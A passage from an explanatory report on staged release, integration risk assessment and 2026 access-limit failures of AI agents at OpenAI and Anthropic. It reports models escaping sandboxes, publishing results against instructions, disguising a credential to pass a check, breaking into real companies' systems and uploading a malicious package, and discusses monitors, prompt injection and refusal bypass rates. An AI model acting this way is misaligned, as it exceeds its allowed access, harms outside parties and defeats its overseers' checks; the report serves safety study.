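Some critics thought even this launch went too far. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a commentary from the same month, acknowledged that plugins were very valuable but said that direct access to the internet and other companies' interfaces seemed like "the least safe possible option".

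### Function calling in June 2023

Less than three months later, OpenAI announced function calling, which let developers connect its models to any tool they liked (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). A developer describes a function to the model, such as one that sends an email, and the model can then output a tool call for it. OpenAI had trained the new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when a function was needed and to produce the call in the right format.

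As Willison (2023) notes, the developer's own code runs the function. OpenAI could remove a plugin from ChatGPT, but it couldn't remove a tool that ran on somebody else's server and could only cut off the developer.

*OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, objected that function calling had none of the safeguards OpenAI had built around plugins. The table shows the safeguards the post listed and what replaced them.

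| Plugins in ChatGPT | Function calling through the API |
|---|---|
| The user confirms before a plugin sends data or takes an action | The developer decides whether to ask |
| OpenAI reviews plugins before listing them | Developers connect their own tools without review |
| ChatGPT calls a plugin only in response to a user's prompt | A developer can let the model take a series of actions with nobody involved |
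| The browser only reads, and code runs in a sandbox | Both depend on what the developer builds |
| OpenAI admits users gradually | Applications using the general model names switch to the new versions two weeks after the announcement |

The last row needs a qualification because GPT-4 still had a waitlist in June. But OpenAI said it would invite many more people over the following weeks and intended to remove the waitlist.

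The LessWrong critics wanted OpenAI to release the feature slowly, and to red-team the updated models and publish the results, as it had for the original GPT-4. They also suggested having a second AI check that actions were safe, helping developers build sandboxes, and watching for malicious use of the API.

OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem in its announcement. It said research questions remained open and mentioned a demonstration in which untrusted data from a tool's output made a model do something its user hadn't intended. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before an action with real-world effects, such as a purchase, but the API didn't enforce either recommendation.

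The best reply to the critics came in the comments under their post. One reader asked whether the feature did more than streamline the work of building agents on GPT models, which people had already been doing for a month or two. Another commenter answered that the new training improved when and how the models used tools, and that the team behind AutoGPT, an early agent program, had seen significant gains in accuracy and reliability after switching to the feature.

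Both comments have a point. OpenAI couldn't have kept tools away from its models by withholding function calling, because anyone can write a program that reads a model's text and acts on it. The Alignment Research Center had done much the same with GPT-4 before its release. But the older method was unreliable, and models sometimes tried to use tools they didn't have. Function calling removed an obstacle that had kept many such agents from being useful, for every developer with access at once. A gradual release would at least have shown which of their tools caused trouble. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* concluded that any functionality added to an API can create new vulnerabilities. The next section covers the security studies of plugins.

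One of the critics' suggestions has since become ordinary practice. Anthropic's auto mode has a second AI check an agent's actions.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Developers can also phase in access before public release. In early 2026, OpenAI had a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. This model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

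Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them. This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way to act outside the sandbox. During an internal evaluation, it got around the restrictions and published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. On another task, it disguised a credential to get past an automated check. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour.

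These were cases of overreach, and the first doesn't look much like power-seeking. The public benchmark's rules required entrants to publish their results on that website, so the model had conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Earlier models had also tried to publish but gave up when they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox, while the new model searched for an hour and found one.

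OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced while another company was testing it. Publishing an improvement in training small language models harmed nobody, but if the model had published customer data, others would likewise have seen it before OpenAI closed the submission.

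OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had found that the model retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

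To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran, so its low severity was partly luck. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, so the comparison is less exact.

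OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it gives neither the number of sessions nor the monitor's detection rate. Still, its description includes all five parts of the procedure in some form, and OpenAI did withdraw access. The specific weaknesses were in OpenAI's internal systems, but a customer's agent built on the same model could well show the same persistence.

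### GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber functions

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to selected organisations first and to other paying customers two days later. It restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions much more tightly.

The reason was that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use the same ability to repair those systems, so OpenAI wanted to make it available to them without also giving it to attackers.

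OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber functions. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. The next stage was Daybreak Blue, a programme for security professionals. Its members could use Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally block cyber requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). IT Brief reported that applicants had to verify their identity, secure their accounts and accept monitoring and limits on use.

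Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. This is a weaker boundary than leaving a tool unconnected, because Astra still has the restricted ability and only training and filters withhold it. When OpenAI tested requests designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model may catch many of the rest, but some people outside the first group will probably still get some of the restricted help.

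OpenAI also took precautions against Astra overreaching on its own. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action and let the work continue, but a task running through the API ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks.

OpenAI told Forlini it would widen cyber access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. This condition is more definite than the one for plugins, but OpenAI set no numerical threshold for it.

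### What a clean stage rules out

A number would help, because a clean record is easy to overrate. Suppose each session has the same probability p of an incident, independently of the others. The chance that n sessions all pass without one is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

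because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean sessions, the incident rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 incidents in a million sessions.

The table applies the rule to the travel company, assuming that each of its fifty employees uses the agent twice a day.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the incident rate | Incidents still possible in a million sessions | Time needed |
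|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 1 working day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 2 working weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 4 years |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. The company can't tell from clean sessions alone whether the rate is zero or close to the limit. Common failures show up sooner. If 5% of sessions went wrong, the first day's 100 sessions would include at least one incident 99.4% of the time.

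The rule also shows how fast to widen access. Suppose the company has had n clean sessions and moves to a stage with k times as many. At the upper bound, the expected number of incidents in the new stage is

kn × 3/n = 3k

If the company doubles its sessions at each stage, it should expect at most six incidents in the next one, however large the stages have become, because the number of clean sessions cancels out. If it jumps from 1,000 sessions to a million, it should expect at most 3,000. Many small expansions therefore expose far fewer people to an undiscovered fault than one large jump, provided the company stops when an incident appears.

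The number of tolerable incidents depends on how much harm each one does. Six wrong dates on refundable reservations are a nuisance, while six emptied bank accounts might end the company. A spending cap makes a short trial more acceptable because it limits the losses from problems the trial missed.

One incident in 1,000 sessions raises the upper bound to about 0.47%. If the company then fixes the fault by changing the model or its tools, it has a new system and should restart the count. For example, the sessions before OpenAI's pause provide little evidence of how often its retrained and newly monitored model overreaches.

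The same arithmetic applies to test results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI built a test based on this attack, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a clear improvement, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, Astra's true rate under those conditions could still be 3%.

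### Why the real risk may be higher

The 3/n bound assumes that later sessions resemble the earlier ones and that somebody notices every incident. Neither is likely to hold for long.

Earlier sessions are poor evidence of how an agent will use a new tool. If the agent could only search for flights, even a million sessions without a problem would not show how it handles payments. In the Tencent experiments described in the previous section, a trial run before the agent had the risky tool would have found no problems.

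Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose the 1,000 clean sessions had ten steps each. That makes 10,000 clean steps, so the upper bound is 0.03% per step. If the agent then takes on tasks of 500 steps at that rate, the chance of an incident in a single task is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^500 ≈ 14%

The company thought it had limited the risk to 0.3% per session. Even 14% may be too low, because the calculation assumes that late steps are no riskier than early ones, and OpenAI's model got worse at remembering its instructions as its tasks went on.

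If reviewers notice only a fraction d of incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate rises to 3/(dn), where n is the number of sessions. A company that catches half of its incidents can therefore rule out only rates above 0.6% after 1,000 sessions with no detected incidents. OpenAI, which has more monitoring than most companies, learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Forlini.

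The users also change between phases. Astra's first cyber testers were organisations with an interest in protecting infrastructure. Their experience can show whether the model refuses legitimate work or exceeds its instructions, but not how often criminals would misuse it, because OpenAI tried to keep criminals out of the group. Attackers also have little reason to design a prompt injection for a product with fifty users. Once the product has a million, one attack might work on all of them, and incidents will no longer be independent.

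The calculation fails if the model can recognise a trial and acts more carefully there, because extra trial sessions then only measure its trial behaviour more precisely. Staged access has some advantage over laboratory tests here because its early users bring real requests and data. But if a company watches its first fifty users closely and later users less closely, a capable model might detect the difference. The company would do better to keep reviewing a random sample of sessions after each expansion, in a way the agent can't see.

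### Arguments over staged release

Even with these limits, a stage can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's evaluations didn't test whether a model would spend an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, and the company found this gap during limited internal use, while few people had access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. The argument favours releasing models, which is in OpenAI's interest, but the gap in its own evaluations is good evidence for it.

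The alternative is to hold a system back until someone has shown it to be safe. The LessWrong critics quoted Yoshua Bengio's call for a policy banning powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world "unless proven safe". If "proven" means ruling out rare failures by trial, few systems could pass, as the table above suggests, and the ban would be almost permanent. That may be the right policy for agents that could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, and it is more honest than running a short trial whose result nobody expects to change the plan.

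Many stages look like steps towards a decision the developer has already made. OpenAI announced its plan to widen access to plugins on the first day, before it had any results from users. On the day Astra launched, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised cyber access, training and support. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that by November the defenders with access to the company's cyber models included the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

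Widening access can be justified, though. The EU agency used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and each now has a published fix. OpenAI has also kept some restrictions, again starting with a limited number of customers when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A developer could best answer the suspicion by stating in advance which results would stop an expansion. A later section covers the EU code's provision on staged access.

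Connecting a model in small stages reduces the number of people harmed, but it doesn't ensure that those people agreed to the risk. The first users of a product usually choose to try it, while someone who receives a fraudulent email from another person's agent does not. In 2023, TechRadar's *ChatGPT plugins are officially here, and I'm already filled with dystopian dread* singled out the plugin from Klarna, a company that lets shoppers pay later, over concerns that a chatbot might persuade people already short of money to borrow more. Internal use is fairer because the developer's own staff are exposed first, but OpenAI's long-running model reached a public website even during internal use.

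Competition pushes developers to shorten their stages. When Astra launched on 3 September, selected business customers had access but subscribers to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan did not. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that subscribers complained publicly and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the rollout. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that OpenAI offered paying users a reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model. By 5 September, OpenAI had opened Astra to all of its main paid plans.

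Two days is hardly enough time to investigate a subtle failure. According to Fortune (2026), that stage also gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity, so safety wasn't the only reason for it. A phased launch is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the developer explains what it is checking.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to move quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the launch as part of the company's rivalry with Anthropic, which had earlier restricted the release of its Mythos model. Forlini adds that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it was withholding some of the functions it most wanted to sell.

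Developers sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure. OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". It paused work on its most capable models again in September, as a later section describes.

Holding back can also make other people less safe. When Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the attack, Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complained in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. A longer first stage for cyber functions gives OpenAI more time to find faults, but it also leaves defenders with worse tools than those attackers for longer.

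## Assessing risk before a third party integrates a model

A staged launch reveals faults only after somebody has connected a model to real systems. Assessing risk before integration is meant to find them earlier, while the design is still easy to change. The model's developer can't do this alone. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers build its models into their own applications and offer those to their users. The customer then decides which tools the model gets, whose data it handles, who uses it and how closely anyone monitors it.

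### What each side knows

The table uses the example of a hospital that wants an agent to rebook outpatients when a doctor cancels a clinic. It sets out what the developer and the hospital each know, and what each should tell the other.

| | The developer | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Test results and known failures, behaviour on long tasks, plans for new versions | Tools, permissions and data, who uses the agent, who checks its work |
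| What it should tell the other before launch | Uses the model is unsuited to, and safeguards the hospital must build itself | What the agent will do, the worst plausible mistake, who can switch it off |
| What it should tell the other afterwards | Changes to the model and newly discovered failures | Incidents, near misses and new uses |

The company that makes the scheduling software also has to contribute to the assessment, because it knows what each permission allows. For example, an account type called "scheduler" might also let its holder edit staff rotas.

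Developers need to tell third parties about behavior such as the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model, described in the previous section. A hospital that relies on its agent stopping at an error message should know about this persistence before switching to such a model.

Developers and the third parties that integrate their models both have reasons to share less than they should. Developers don't like to disclose failures, and hospitals, for example, can't hand over patient records. The next section describes 2026 incidents that involved partners' misconfigured environments, and a later section covers what the law requires companies to share.

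### Listing the permissions

The assessment starts by listing everything the agent's account can do and comparing it with what the job needs. Suppose the hospital's standard scheduling account can view every clinic, move or cancel appointments, text patients, change a clinic's whole timetable and create accounts for new staff. The agent needs only some of these permissions to rebook outpatients.

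Assessors should look first for permissions an agent could use to gain more permissions, such as the ability to create accounts, change roles or issue access tokens. These matter most if the agent is seeking power, as the earlier example of one account and three tools showed.

### Granting access as a control action

The hospital could use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to trace how a permission could harm a patient. STPA comes from safety-critical industries, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies it to AI. STPA treats safety as a control problem in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Here, the controller is the hospital's operations manager, and the process is the agent and the calendar. Accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

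The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, the loss is harm from late treatment, and the hazard is an urgent patient without an appointment in time.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they get.
3. List the control actions and work out how each could be unsafe.
4. Work out why somebody might take, or fail to take, each of those actions.

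The paper's catalogue of control actions includes granting an AI system access, alongside deploying it and shutting it down. People tend to think of permissions as settings that somebody chose once. Treating the grant as an action makes it something a manager can get wrong, and STPA distinguishes four ways of doing so. The paper mentions permissions only briefly, but the four ways apply easily to the hospital:

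- The manager withholds access the agent needs. The agent can move appointments but can't see how urgent they are, so it postpones a suspected cancer case like a routine check.
- She grants access that creates a hazard. The account also covers chemotherapy, and the agent moves one session without adjusting the rest of the course.
- She grants access at the wrong time. The hospital is halfway through changing calendars, and the agent books patients into slots that no longer exist.
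- She leaves access in place for too long. The agent gets extra permissions for a strike weekend and still has them in the spring, when nobody is checking its work.

An agent that can change things but can't see the information it needs may be more dangerous than one with slightly broader access. Companies that think of least privilege simply as removing access are likely to overlook this risk.

The fourth step is to look for causes. One is a mistaken "process model", the paper's term for the controller's understanding of how the system works. The manager may think that outpatient access excludes chemotherapy, when the software files chemotherapy under outpatients. Poor feedback could keep her from finding out. If her dashboard counts completed rebookings, an appointment the agent delayed by nine weeks looks like a success.

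The paper also describes controllers who know they should intervene but won't, because they depend on the system. If the hospital has reassigned the clerks who used to rebook patients by hand, the manager may tolerate errors she would once have found unacceptable. Assessors should therefore check that the hospital could manage for a few days without the agent.

In the two entries on permissions, the AI system understands the process better than its controller does and disregards an instruction. Suppose the manager tells the agent to fill slots strictly in order of booking, and the agent makes an exception for a patient who urgently needs to be seen. The agent may be right about that patient, but the manager, who sees only a broken rule, may impose a stricter one and make things worse. A similar correction backfires in the paper's example of an agent that monitors chats for bomb threats. It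 would be safer for the agent to report the conflict and wait.

STPA can't guarantee that the hospital has identified every danger, and the paper doesn't claim that the method is complete or better than other methods. The paper's catalogue covers a simple arrangement in which people control one system directly, so it leaves out dangers that arise when several agents interact. The paper also doesn't offer a solution to misalignment.

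### Reversibility and reach

Whether staff can undo a mistake depends on time as well as software. Moving an appointment back takes one click, but only until another patient takes the slot or the original date passes. In practice, a mistake is reversible if

T_notice + T_repair < T_harm

where the three terms are the time until somebody notices it, the time needed to repair it and the time until it does harm. If staff review the agent's changes every Friday and the agent wrongly moves a Wednesday appointment on Monday, they will find the error two days too late. Reviewing changes to the coming week's appointments every day would catch it.

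Reach is the number of people a fault affects before somebody stops it. For repeated small errors, this is roughly

N = r × e × t

where r is the number of changes per hour, e is the share that are wrong, and t is the number of hours until somebody notices. At 200 changes an hour, with 2% wrong and eight hours before anyone notices, the agent gives 32 patients a wrong appointment. A cap of 20 changes an hour reduces this to about three. The cap costs little, since a cancelled clinic with 30 patients would still take only an hour and a half to rebook.

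These ratings lead to different limits for different permissions:

| Permission | Can staff undo a mistake? | Patients one action can affect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| View slots and urgency | Not if the data leaks | One or more | Only the clinics the agent covers |
| Move an appointment | Until the slot fills or the date passes | One | 20 an hour, with staff approval for urgent patients |
| Cancel without rebooking | Yes, if somebody notices the missing patient | One | Staff approve each cancellation |
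| Text a patient | No | One | Fixed wording, sent only after the booking succeeds |
| Change a clinic's timetable | Slowly | Hundreds | Remove |
| Create staff accounts | Only if somebody finds the account | Potentially all | Remove |

### Testing with the real tools

The hospital should then test the agent on a copy of its real scheduling system, filled with invented patients, because a simulated tool does only what its programmer expected. The real system might save a booking but time out before confirming it, and an agent that tries again would then book the patient twice.

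The tests should include awkward cases, such as two patients with the same name, a clinic with no free slots for months, and a note in a patient's record with instructions for AI assistants. Testers should also record what the agent tried and failed to do. If the software stops the agent from opening the chemotherapy calendar, the attempt harms nobody, but it is a warning of what might happen if somebody later widens the agent's access.

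Before launch, the hospital should list what would trigger a new assessment. The list should include any new model version, prompt, tool, permission or clinic, any update to the scheduling software, and any serious incident. It should also include cuts to the staff who check the agent's work, which are easy to forget because the software stays the same.

### OpenAI's review of applications

Model developers have also screened integrations themselves. In the days of GPT-3, OpenAI had an App Review process for applications built on its models. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in November 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and instead relied on automated and manual monitoring for policy violations.

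When OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, it expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice that a developer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum. This reasoning has some merit, because monitoring covers how people use an application, while a reviewer sees only what the developer plans to build. But monitoring starts after launch, and OpenAI can't see everything a customer's software does with a tool call.

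The same developer asked whether the policy now allowed applications where users supply their own OpenAI access keys. Another replied that the question had come up before and that he still wasn't sure there was a definitive answer. A review may have faults, but it at least gives developers someone to ask about their own case.

OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement among the changes for 2026, along with clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. Reviewing a few sensitive kinds of use in advance takes far less work than reviewing every application, but it depends on customers describing their uses honestly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, call responsible use "a shared priority". That is reasonable, since the developer and the customer each know things the other doesn't, but it doesn't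 specify who has to check what.

### Two studies of the plugin store

Unlike applications, ChatGPT plugins still had to pass OpenAI's review before entering its store, and OpenAI said it would remove any that changed after approval. Two groups of researchers studied the results.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They listed ways in which plugins, users and the platform could harm one another, and checked each plugin's description and technical specification against the list. They then installed and tested the plugins that looked risky.

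Researchers found examples of seven kinds of risk in ChatGPT plugins. One plugin for managing servers asked users for their password or private key. Another, for Amazon sellers, made ChatGPT answer only in English for the rest of the session, even if the user never used the plugin. Expedia's plugin instructed ChatGPT to use it for any travel question, and ChatGPT did so without asking which service the user preferred, although the researchers had also installed two competing travel plugins.

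Iqbal and colleagues didn't count how many plugins had each problem, and they stress that some problems may have come from bugs or poor design rather than malice. Even so, a reviewer who compared what each plugin requested with what it needed should have questioned the request for a private key. According to the paper, OpenAI had assigned a single person to review every published plugin. The store had grown to 799 plugins by August.

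*Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) was a larger study of a different weakness. The researchers collected 1,038 plugins between November 2023 and April 2024 and tested whether outsiders could access them. Each plugin had a configuration file containing the details ChatGPT needed to reach the plugin's service. The researchers searched the open web for these files, then sent requests to the services from outside ChatGPT. They repeated the checks on 9 April 2024, the plugin store's last day.

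| Problem | Plugins affected at first | On 9 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could read the configuration file | 368 | 282 |
| Details shown to users differed from those given to OpenAI | 69 | 61 |
| The service answered outsiders and required no authentication | 141 | 89 |
| The service answered outsiders although it was supposed to require authentication | 24 | 17 |
| The service answered outsiders who used a token from the exposed file | 8 | 5 |

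Not all of the 141 open services are alarming, since a weather plugin can give anyone a forecast without doing harm. The 32 in the last two rows are worse because their developers had meant to restrict access. The mismatched details matter for any review because users may not have seen what OpenAI had approved. Yan and colleagues also found that 271 plugins linked to legal documents that nobody could open. Neither study found that anyone had used these weaknesses to harm users.

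OpenAI told Iqbal and colleagues that the issues they had found posed no security risk to its platform. It acknowledged the findings of Yan and colleagues but said that fixing the problems was outside its scope. At least one plugin maker had reported a problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, and OpenAI hadn't done so. Each side could regard a fault as the other's responsibility, which is a good reason to agree before launch on who will fix what.

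### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

After the plugin store closed, Yan and colleagues found 417 of its plugins still available as custom versions of ChatGPT in its successor, the GPT Store. Of those, 41 still answered requests from outside.

OpenAI has one set of terms for three ways of connecting outside services to ChatGPT: apps built with its development kit, custom connectors created in ChatGPT's developer mode, and actions in custom GPTs. Developers accept the terms by creating an app, so the terms bind them even if no one at OpenAI has examined it. The terms give OpenAI grounds to act against a bad connector, but OpenAI needs another way to detect one.

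Many newer connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The hospital could put its scheduling system behind a small program called an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol could use the tools the server provides. The hospital would not have to write a separate connection for every model. But MCP also makes central review harder, because the operator of an app directory can vet the servers it lists but has no control over those that people connect from elsewhere.

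Whoever runs an MCP server can change its tools after a review, as plugin makers could. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host plugins' code themselves so they could check every update. An integrator can get some of this protection by keeping a copy of the tool descriptions it approved and blocking the connection if they change. This won't detect a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same.

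### A government test of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT agent. This was a demanding case because OpenAI had given the agent a browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built before attacking the released version.

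OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in an OpenAI product. CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers because the product had other protections. But by combining expertise in conventional computer security and in AI agents, its team built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. Reviewers who judged each flaw separately might well have passed the product, which is a strong argument for testing an integration as a whole.

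The details come from OpenAI, though NIST, the US standards agency, also says that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The test was voluntary and covered OpenAI's product with OpenAI's own tools, so even if it had found no problems, the hospital would have learned little about an agent connected to its scheduling system.

External testers can find more vulnerabilities when the developer gives them greater access. When AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Real attackers would have had much more trouble finding some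 of these vulnerabilities. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration of this kind can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release.

### Why one review is not enough

A single assessment goes out of date quickly, because an integration has many parts. The hospital's has at least six, if one counts the model, the prompt, the scheduling software and three tools. If each has an independent 10% chance of changing in a given month, the chance that none has changed after m months is

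0.9^(6m)

This is 53% after one month and about 2% after six. Most of the changes will be trivial, so repeating the whole assessment each time would be wasteful. The hospital could rerun its saved tests after any change and repeat the full assessment only for new permissions, new kinds of patient and new models.

Safeguards can also weaken without any update. The STAMP/STPA paper notes that organisations relax them after a period without incidents, which may have been luck. It recommends regular audits to catch this, and a formal check whenever somebody changes the system.

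People who approve integrations tend to gain from approving them. A larger selection of plugins made ChatGPT more attractive, and developers earn money whenever a customer's agent uses their models. At a hospital considering a scheduling agent, the team that proposed it wants to see it used, so someone who doesn't report to that team should make the final decision. Government testers have less to gain from approval, but they can't examine every hospital's scheduling agent.

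When a developer openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, others can integrate the model without asking permission. If the model runs on somebody else's computers, the developer can't suspend an account or watch for misuse. Such a model is easier to assess in one respect, because it stays the same until the hospital replaces it. But the developer can't make an integrator assess it. The companies that run the applications can still restrict what agents do in them. The maker of the scheduling software can refuse write access to agents, or cap how many appointments they may change, whichever model they use.

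## How access limits failed in 2026 and what developers changed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly found that access limits on their own agents had failed. Some limits were not in force, which is why somebody has to check that limits are switched on. Agents broke through other limits or did things the rules didn't mention. In one case, a monitor caught an agent, but people took hours to stop it. These failures happened in training, evaluation and internal use, often with safeguards removed, so they are only partial evidence about released agents.

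### Internet access that nobody knew about

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations.

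The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither company noticed until the review.

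In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

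In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

Models attacked real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how often models misbehave when a limit is missing. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because the model could have got online, and doesn't say in how many it did. If the connection was open in only 600 of them, the models attacked in 1% of the runs where they had the opportunity.

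### The environment or the model

At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to the prompt, everything the models could reach was part of the exercise, so they had good reason to treat it that way. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also attributes the incidents more to the evaluation supply chain than to the models, because one partner had built all four test environments.

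By September, Anthropic had partly revised its view. It restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

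Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of scope might well have helped. The research model's decision to stop looks less impressive because it carried on in most reruns.

Both explanations can be right, because an escape requires a model that attempts it and an environment that allows it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and isolating a test environment is easier than making a model behave well under every misunderstanding. But somebody will eventually misconfigure another environment, and the harm will then depend on how the model behaves. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The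 newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would do the same on the real internet.

None of this is strong evidence of power-seeking. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models stayed focused on the evaluations they had been assigned. In the most suggestive episode, Mythos 5 tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could open an email account, which it needed to upload the package. It stopped trying to get money once it found a free email provider. Overreach describes this better than a general drive to acquire resources does, although a power-seeking agent would need the same skills.

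### The escape to Hugging Face

In July, several OpenAI models broke out of containment during a test of their cybersecurity skills, which the company ran with some safeguards reduced. The models communicated through channels they weren't authorised to use, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. At least one of the flaws was previously unknown, so checking the configuration beforehand would not have revealed it. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

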